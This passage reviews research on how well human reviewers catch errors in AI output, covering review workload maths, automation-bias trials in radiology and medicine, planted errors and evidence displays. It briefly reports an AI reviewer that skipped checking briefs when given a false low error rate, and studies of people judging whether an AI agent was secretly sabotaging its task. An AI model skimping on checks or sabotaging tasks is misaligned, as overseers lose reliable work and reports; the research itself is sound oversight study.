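Suppose a team has 200 hours a week to review outputs and each review takes 3 minutes, so it can check 4,000 a week. If the 2% system produces 10,000 outputs a week and the team checks 4,000 at random, about 172 errors remain. If the volume doubles, coverage falls from 40% to 20% and about 372 errors remain. The number of remaining errors more than doubles, even though the system and the reviewers are as accurate as before.

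Rushing also makes reviews worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners who were given fewer hours per application when they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

An organisation also has to choose whether to fix the score threshold for review or the share of outputs reviewed. If it fixes the threshold, the workload can swing widely, as Yorke's experiment showed. If it always sends the lowest-scoring 10% to reviewers, the workload is predictable, but more errors get through when the system makes more of them. A sensible compromise is to keep the threshold and hold back any outputs reviewers don't have time to check, provided a delay does less harm than an error.

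### The incentive to stop checking

As a system improves, reviewers find fewer errors per hour and have less reason to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the decision. Suppose a reviewer who looks for an error takes 5 minutes on average to find it, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and an error that gets through costs 600. Finding an error then saves 590 minutes. If a share q of drafts is wrong, the first minute of checking has about a q/5 chance of finding an error, so it pays for itself only when q is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. (This is close to the earlier break-even point of 0.8% only by coincidence, since Lijo's model has no harmful corrections.)

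Above that rate, the best time to stop is when another minute of checking is no longer worth the time. That is after about 12 minutes for a system that is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 minutes for one that is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. The more accurate system doesn't lower that share, because the reviewer spends less time checking its drafts. Making errors easier to find does lower it. If each figure linked to its source and the average search took 1 minute, the share would fall to about 0.17%.

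The reviewer may bear only part of the loss from a mistake. If an error loses the organisation 600 minutes but the reviewer only 60, the reviewer's threshold for checking is 10%, while the organisation's is 0.85%. A reviewer who considered only their own time would stop checking a system that the organisation still needs checked.

It is reasonable to stop checking once the error rate is low enough, but someone has to show that it is low enough. By Lijo's calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85% requires auditing 352 drafts and finding no errors. When people stop checking, they also stop collecting the data that would show a later rise in errors, which is another reason to keep auditing a random sample.

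In October 2026, Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs that each contained nine figures from company accounts. Some briefs had one figure deliberately altered. The instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

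When Lijo told the reviewer that 10% or more of the briefs were wrong, it always checked every figure. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of them. It rarely checked just a few figures. These choices were roughly right for the times it had been given, since leaving a brief unchecked at a 2% error rate loses 12 minutes on average and a full check takes 27. Lijo says the test is not direct evidence about people.

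The AI reviewer did much worse when the stated error rate was false. With 30% of briefs wrong, it let no errors through when given the true rate. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Checking less saved about 21 minutes per brief, but under the stated penalties, the missed errors amounted to a loss of 135 minutes per brief. Instructing the reviewer to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the 3% figure was unverified but still checked nothing.

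## Experiments on how often people catch wrong AI output

The examples in the previous section assumed that reviewers catch 60% of a system's errors. In experiments that show people wrong AI output, catch rates range from about 20% to about 80%. In several of these experiments, people were less likely to reach the right answer after seeing an AI's wrong one than when they worked alone.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

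Suppose a doctor working alone reads 70% of scans correctly, and an AI reads 90% correctly. When the doctor can see the AI's answers, they are right on 95% of the scans the AI gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. The doctor's overall accuracy rises from 70% to 87.5%, so a hospital that looked only at this increase would conclude that the two work well together.

The doctor misses 80% of the AI's errors and changes 5% of its right answers into wrong ones. By the break-even formula in the previous section, review at these rates improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time. This AI is wrong 10% of the time, so it is more accurate without the doctor.

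To detect this, researchers have to measure separately how often people catch the AI's wrong answers and how often they change its correct answers to wrong ones, instead of averaging over all cases.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 radiographers and radiography students whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. The participants answered once on their own and again after seeing an AI's diagnosis. The AI's diagnosis was right for only 12 of the 21 examinations, but the participants' overall accuracy still rose from 52.2% to 60.6%.

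When the AI was right, participants' accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6% after they saw its diagnosis. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%, and among students it fell from 59.0% to 49.4%. The fall for the whole group is based on only 92 final decisions and could be due to chance. Still, participants were initially more accurate on the examinations the AI got wrong, where a human check should be most useful, and they lost some of that advantage.

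### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on this subject is *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to place mammograms in the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. After ten mammograms with right suggestions, the radiologists read another 40, of which 12 had wrong ones. Their accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion:

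| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a right suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares different mammograms, not the same ones with and without a suggestion. Some of those with wrong suggestions may have been hard to classify anyway, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall the suggestions caused. The experiment also counted radiologists as wrong if they chose a neighbouring category, even if the patient's treatment would have been the same. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes more generally that the evidence of AI impairing doctors' performance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which can't establish how large the effect is.

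*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment in which nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with AI and once without, a comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

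The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at these places in 63.3% of their readings without AI, but in only 23.3% with AI. The three very experienced readers were certain of this in 63.3% of their readings both with and without AI.

Readers also said whether the patient needed another examination, which is closer to what matters for the patient. When shown the AI's false alarms, the inexperienced readers recommended no follow-up in 8 of 30 readings, compared with 20 of 30 without AI. The very experienced readers did so in 21 of 30, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. If a false alarm counts as caught when the reader recommends no follow-up, the inexperienced readers caught 27% and the very experienced readers caught 70%.

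The AI also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. With or without AI, the nine readers correctly cleared an average of 79% of patients who had no aneurysm. Among the inexperienced readers, that share fell from 81% without AI to 66% with it, but there were so few readings that the fall could be due to chance.

The experiment had only three readers in each group, so it is weak evidence that experience protects against false alarms. It also didn't test aneurysms that the AI missed. The radiologists said they trusted the software's high sensitivity and worried little about misses, so experienced readers might have done worse if the AI had failed to mark an aneurysm.

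### Doctors and nurses with misleading advice

A language model's advice comes with reasons, which may make a wrong answer more convincing than a mark on a scan. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half got unmodified recommendations, and the other half got ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

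The doctors given recommendations with no planted errors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others. Three doctors who didn't know which group they were scoring also graded diagnostic reasoning more broadly, and the average scores were 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second.

These averages understate the harm because half of the second group's cases had sound advice. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the three unaltered cases, they got about 62% of the altered ones right, which is an estimate of their catch rate. The rate was probably lower among doctors who read the bad advice, because only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

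Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the general effect of bad information. A faulty textbook or a mistaken colleague might mislead a doctor just as easily. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a human source. It also had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of the altered cases the doctors would otherwise have diagnosed correctly. The result still matters to a hospital deciding whether to rely on doctors to check an AI, because the patient gets the wrong diagnosis whatever the explanation.

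In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested an AI tool that predicts which intensive care patients will need emergency attention. They describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, reviewed ten past cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, either without AI, with its prediction, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

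Compared with working without AI, participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases when the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. At 100% worse, participants were no more concerned about emergencies than about other patients, and above 100% they were more concerned about the other patients.

The AI did badly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so in principle each could have made up for the other's weaknesses. Instead, the misleading predictions cancelled the nurses' advantage. Morey and colleagues say that years of experience didn't reliably predict who would recover from the AI's mistakes, unlike in the two radiology experiments. The experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it can't settle that disagreement alone. It also measured changes in concern, so it doesn't give a catch rate.

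### Bad information from people and from AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece treated an AI's mistakes differently from a person's. It presented the same mistakes to teachers and changed only who had supposedly made them. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI, and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

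| Version | Average distance from fair mark, human label | Average distance from fair mark, AI label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%. The labels made no statistically significant difference for lenient marks.

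A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points from the fair mark, and one who corrected it fully was at zero. An average distance of 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers did each or that everyone moved the mark halfway, so the 22% doesn't mean that 22% fewer teachers corrected the mark. In either case, the teachers removed only about half of the error in the harsh version, even though they could have found the fair mark by counting the correct answers.

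Most of the uncorrected error would therefore have remained if a colleague had given the mark. The AI label accounts for less than a fifth of that error in the harsh version, which supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that bad information misleads people whatever its source. But an extra 0.3 points on every harsh mark could matter if an AI marked thousands of exams too strictly.

Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people see strictness as a sign of competence. The effect was largest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. But the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so this is weak evidence that people who are enthusiastic about AI are worse at checking it.

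The experiment isolates the effect of the label, but an AI may also argue differently from a person. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with AI and human advisers. Participants accepted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the person's 65% of the time. An AI that explains a wrong answer fluently could therefore mislead more people than a colleague who makes the same mistake.

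### Following an assistant known to be unreliable

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people stop following an AI that is always wrong. Psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued always for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

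In the first experiment, the students learned the right answer after each conversation. The assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of its students in the fifth conversation. In a survey right afterwards, they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

Following the assistant wasn't always a mistake, because in the fifth conversation it sometimes argued for the truth. The student had also been very unsure about the question. But when Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling students the right answers, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 89% of them, almost as many as the always-right one (90%).

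Their third experiment, with 420 students, was a much stricter test. The last question was one that the student had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students it persuaded in conversation:

| Assistant's first four answers | Students told the right answers | Students not told |
|---|---:|---:|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
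| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback helped the students resist an assistant with a bad record but made them more vulnerable to one with a good record. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no statistically significant difference. Students who saw only a statement of the supposed right answer were much harder to mislead: 17% of them changed their answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

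People can know that an assistant makes mistakes and still miss a particular one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment, 81.6% of participants who received no warning reported noticing errors in an AI's results. But those who followed its biased advice more freely tended to find it more helpful.

Feedback is also harder to learn from when it doesn't directly contradict the AI. DHInsights describes experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. Doctors treated the patients and saw who recovered, but still judged the treatment partly by the AI's classification. They believed the treatment worked even when patients recovered just as often without it, and did no better than lay people had in an earlier experiment. These doctors had to compare recovery rates across many patients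 to find the AI's error, whereas in Jones and colleagues' experiments one revealed answer was enough to prove the assistant wrong.

### Three raters and two kinds of AI help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It reports 35,613 judgements that 416 online workers made on 3,957 questions in July and August 2026. Some questions asked whether a chatbot was lying, whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task, or whether a plan for a robot was dangerous. Others tested factual knowledge or reasoning. Shi and colleagues treated the most common answer from three people as a committee's answer.

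Some committees worked without AI, and others had one of two kinds of AI help. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller tasks and filled in answers where its confidence was high. People could edit these answers.

The table compares the committees' accuracy with and without help. The figures for questions the models got right follow from the other published results.

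| Questions | Unassisted | With AI help |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Help from Sonnet** | | |
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Sonnet right | about 76% | about 84% |
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| **Help from Gemini** | | |
| Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Gemini right | about 78% | about 89% |
| All | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Sonnet's help made almost no difference to people's overall accuracy, and Gemini's improved it slightly. But on the questions each model got wrong, its help was associated with a fall of about 40% in the share that people answered correctly, so people were worse at catching its errors. Gemini's help improved overall accuracy only because people made fewer mistakes on the questions that Gemini could already answer.

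Offering several answers didn't make people much better at rejecting a wrong one. On the questions about lying, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list chose the right one. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it had already filled in 96% of the smaller tasks.

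The effects varied greatly by subject. Help from either model raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness, but Sonnet's help lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. People identified 89.7% of dangerous robot plans without AI, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

### What the comparison can't establish

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They recruited people for each kind of help in separate studies and have no record of assigning them at random. If the people who worked without AI were more careful or knew more, that could explain some of the difference. But it is hard to explain this way why people with AI help did worse on questions the models got wrong, because they did better on questions the models got right.

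The people also didn't necessarily see the wrong answers that the table counts. Shi and colleagues used a separate test of each model to decide whether it was right or wrong on a question. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web during that test but not while helping people. The 20.6% is therefore only an approximate catch rate. The 36.7% is the share of Sonnet's errors that the unassisted people's independent answers would have corrected. It isn't a catch rate, because those people weren't reviewing anything.

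Small faults in the data can also produce a false result. On the questions about cultures, Shi and colleagues' software at first discarded 25.8% of the answers from people without AI because of how they had typed them, but only 0.08% of the answers from people with Gemini's help. This difference accounted for most of Gemini's apparent benefit on those questions until the researchers corrected it.

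### Deciding when to use the human answer

People and models made different mistakes, so combining their answers could have raised accuracy a lot. On 12.7% of all questions, the unassisted committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. A rule that always chose whichever was right would have been 78.0% accurate, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Each model's errors overlapped less with people's than with the other model's, so a person was a more independent check than a second model.

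But Shi and colleagues couldn't find a rule that reliably chose the right answer. They tested 260 combinations of questions, confidence scores and sources of answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the rules were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

The rules relied on confidence, which only moderately predicted whether an answer was correct. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, while agreement among the three people had an AUROC of 0.64. People who had Gemini's help were more confident, so a rule that picked the more confident answer picked theirs more often.

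### Rejecting advice that is right

People can also rely on an AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. If both are based on the same shadow, for example, their agreement is weaker evidence of disease than if they were based on different signs.

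*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar result in a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Many of the doctors with access must have either not asked for the model's better answer or not accepted it.

These results are consistent with the experiments on wrong advice, because a reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can accept many wrong answers and also reject many right ones. Telling such reviewers to be more sceptical would raise both the catch rate and the rate of harmful corrections, so the residual error rate could rise or fall.

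### Why no single catch rate transfers

The experiments that allow a catch rate to be calculated or estimated give very different figures:

| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | People right when the AI was wrong | People right on the same cases without AI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | 20–46% | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues | False alarms in 10 of 20 scans | 27–70% | 63–67% |
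| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | about 62% | Not measured |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 examinations | 57.5% | 62.3% |
| Jones and colleagues, third experiment | 1 or 5 of 5 conversations | 33–79% | 100%, by design |
| Shi and colleagues | About 35% of questions | 21–22% | 36–37% |

Most of these rates are between about 20% and 70%, including that of the peer reviewers, who found about a third of planted errors. But the same percentage can reflect very different levels of skill. On a yes-or-no question, someone tossing a coin would catch half of the errors and wrongly reject half of the correct answers. The radiographers' 57.5% is therefore only slightly better than guessing, while the very experienced radiologists' 45.5% is more impressive because they had to choose among several categories.

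Errors were also far more common in most of these experiments than in a system good enough to use. Jones and colleagues' third experiment suggests that this could make the catch rates higher than they would be in real use. Among students who received feedback, 79% resisted a wrong answer from an assistant that had been wrong four times, but only 33% resisted one from an assistant that had been right four times. A system that is wrong 2% of the time would usually give many more than four right answers in a row before each mistake.

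Most participants also had little to lose. The teachers earned €0.50 for a charity by completing the survey, and the students' conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Many of the radiographers looked at X-rays on their phones. A doctor responsible for a real patient may check more carefully and can order another test, but may also have other patients waiting.

Higher stakes may not make people better at correcting every kind of error. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI's alarm for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Fear of being sued could therefore make a radiologist search harder for a missed aneurysm but also send more healthy patients for tests.

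The errors also differ between experiments. Qazi and colleagues inserted errors deliberately, while Shi and colleagues chose subjects on which models often fail. An organisation's own system may make errors that are easier or harder to spot than those in either study. Software agents that act while a person watches also leave that person less time to find errors.

Overestimating how many errors reviewers catch could let too many serious ones through. Suppose a hospital tolerates one serious error in 1,000 finished notes, and its reviewers make no harmful corrections. The AI can then make one serious error in about 300 notes if reviewers catch 70% of them, but only one in 800 if they catch 20%. Until the hospital has measured how many errors its own reviewers catch in its own notes, the lower catch rate is the safer assumption.

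## What makes reviewers better or worse at catching errors

A hospital whose reviewers catch only 20% of serious errors can look for a more accurate AI or try to raise the catch rate. The share of errors a reviewer catches may vary widely with how common errors are, what the screen shows and how much time the reviewer has. Some ways of raising the catch rate work better than others, and a widely recommended one, asking reviewers to make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer, failed in a recent trial.

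### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Psychologists usually study this by asking volunteers to search for a target, such as a letter T among many Ls. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%, although the targets were no harder to see.

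Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread these out enough that only about 1% of all scans showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single test session.

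| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The clinic missed 15 of the 50 cancers, and all six radiologists in the test session found seven of those 15. Prevalence wasn't the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists also knew the session was a test, but knowing that no patient depended on them should have made them less careful.

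Caruso and colleagues combined results from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. On average, people remained about as good at telling targets from everything else, but they required stronger evidence before reporting one. Smaller studies tended to find larger increases in the evidence people required, so the average probably overstates the increase.

It is partly sensible for radiologists to want stronger evidence when cancer is rare, because a faint shadow is much less likely to be cancer when one woman in 300 has it than when one in two does. Suppose radiologists screened 10,000 women, 30 of whom had cancer. With the miss and false-alarm rates from the test session instead of those from the clinic, they would find about five more cancers but recall about 700 more healthy women, though the difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Whether that is an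 improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a more accurate AI system can make its reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of the final outputs are wrong. An update then cuts the system's error rate to 2%, but the catch rate falls to 60% because errors are now rare, so 0.8% of the final outputs are wrong. The update reduces the final error rate by a factor of 2.5, but would have reduced it by a factor of five if reviewers still caught 80% of errors.

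### Planted errors

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can plant some. Many airports do this in baggage screening. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the screener notices the item and, if so, displays a message that the threat was fictitious.

The practice also measures the catch rate. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score too low have to retrain and pass a test before they can work again.

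Planting errors can also make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for target letters that appeared in only a tenth of the displays. When they mixed in displays that always contained a target, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. In an experiment with two kinds of target, the share they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

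Students improved only at finding the kinds of target that Becker and colleagues planted. When the researchers had students look for both Ts and Os but planted only one of the two, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at letters resembling the target planted most often, which suggests why. A hospital that planted only wrong doses in its AI-drafted notes might therefore make its doctors better at catching wrong doses but no better at noticing a missing allergy.

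Not every test of planted targets has been favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared having two people read every image with having one person read each image along with many planted targets, for the same total amount of work. Planting raised both the share of targets found and the share of false alarms, but didn't convincingly improve readers' ability to tell targets from non-targets. The volunteers weren't radiologists, and only 13 of them did the initial reading under both methods. The study compared planting with using a second reader, so it doesn't show that planting is useless where there is only one reader.

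Feedback also affects how readily reviewers report errors. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right made them even more reluctant to report a rare target, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Giving feedback only on planted errors avoids this, because each of those cases contains an error.

A catch rate on planted errors can be misleading if the errors are too easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the planted images, and 34% looked unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through a shoe or lay on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners in undercover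 tests in the United States. Those tests covered whole checkpoints, so they aren't directly comparable with the 88%, but the testers were trying to get past the screeners, as a real attacker would.

Planted errors, even realistic ones, show only how well reviewers catch errors of the same kinds. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes this point about AI-written research, where someone could plant a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test but not an error that nobody has thought of. Planting copies of errors that earlier audits found in the system's output would help, but it would still leave out the kinds those audits missed.

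Estimating reviewers' catch rate by planting errors requires a fair number of them. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, their true catch rate could be from about 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60–79%. Before the output reaches anyone, the organisation also has to remove every planted error that reviewers missed.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. Many researchers therefore recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, or design that makes people think a problem through instead of accepting a suggestion.

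*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which cognitive forcing, which makes people think before accepting an AI's answer, reduced over-reliance on AI, although people liked it less than designs that let them act quickly. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, including lay people and primary care doctors, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Those who saw the AI's suggestion first deferred to it more, even among the doctors.

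Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues found no such benefit in a trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

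The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they made it less accurate as the experiment went on. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last. They also paired each of the last sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is the share of errors caught. Participants who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%, and those who judged first caught 52%. Random guessing would have caught 50%. Each group had only 24 people, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but there is no sign that judging first helped.

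When people judged the heart sounds first, their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but they then changed many right answers to match the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own initial answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study also answered first, and they lost accuracy in the same way when the AI's diagnosis was wrong.

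It isn't clear why the trial and the skin study had conflicting results. Nearly half of the participants in the trial had no professional experience, but Schlicker and colleagues found that experience didn't affect the trial's results. The AI failed unusually quickly and completely, so the trial doesn't show how people would respond to a fault that affects one case in twenty.

Only six of the 48 participants reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. One person sees too few cases to notice such a change easily. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time on their own and their errors are independent of the AI's. They would disagree with the AI on 30% of cases if it were right 90% of the time, and on 45% if it were right 60% of the time. Over ten heart sounds, disagreements would rise from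 about three to four or five. Over the 240 first answers that a group of 24 gives in one block, they would rise from about 72 to 108, which a hospital could easily detect.

First judgements can therefore be useful even if they don't improve the final answers, but only if somebody records and counts them. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions.

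A compulsory confirmation button is a much weaker measure. The system tested in *Usable Is Not Enough* helps researchers review scientific literature and makes them approve each stage of the AI's work. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants still rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries as high.

### Showing evidence or a verdict

The information reviewers see may matter as much as its timing. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested nine ways for an AI to help people check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They focused on 280 sentences that the AI checker was unsure about. The checker was right on only 60.5% of these, and people without help did better.

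Some people saw the AI's search results and the passages it had picked out as evidence. Others also saw its reasoning and its verdict on whether the sentence was accurate:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

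The fullest displays helped reviewers most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, so they made no clear difference overall. Adding the AI's confidence didn't fix this. Showing evidence without a verdict was the only approach that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made no difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the AI's choice of passages.

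Combining this display with routing reduced errors. The AI alone was wrong on 12.3% of the 1,918 sentences. When people with the evidence display decided the 280 doubtful ones by majority vote, the error rate fell to 8.7%.

The advantage disappeared as the same pool of people gained practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence display no longer helped on the doubtful sentences, and the full display, which included the verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were without help. An organisation that chose its display by testing new staff could therefore be making experienced staff less accurate a few months later.

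Evidence also does little to help people catch errors once they have decided the AI is right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Participants read answers written by GPT-4 and then researched them online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong. The suggestions gave no overall advantage.

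These results seem to conflict, but the experiments differed in whether people saw the AI's answer before the evidence. Recchia and colleagues' participants saw a complete answer before they began their research. They knew the model was usually right, and they could look for pages that agreed with it. Jain and colleagues' evidence display left out the verdict. Hiding the verdict until people have read the evidence might therefore be the important step, although the two experiments also used different questions and neither tested this directly.

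In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI less relied more on the underlying sources. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The relationship was weak, with trust accounting for about 8% of the variation, but it suggests that the people most likely to accept a mistake may benefit least from a link to the source.

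If the AI gives reasons, specific ones seem to help reviewers more. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, reports that explanations citing particular evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

### A warning about doubtful advice

Another approach is to leave the AI's advice on the screen but warn people when it may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

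Half of the doctors also received a two-part nudge: ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Reviewers then scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

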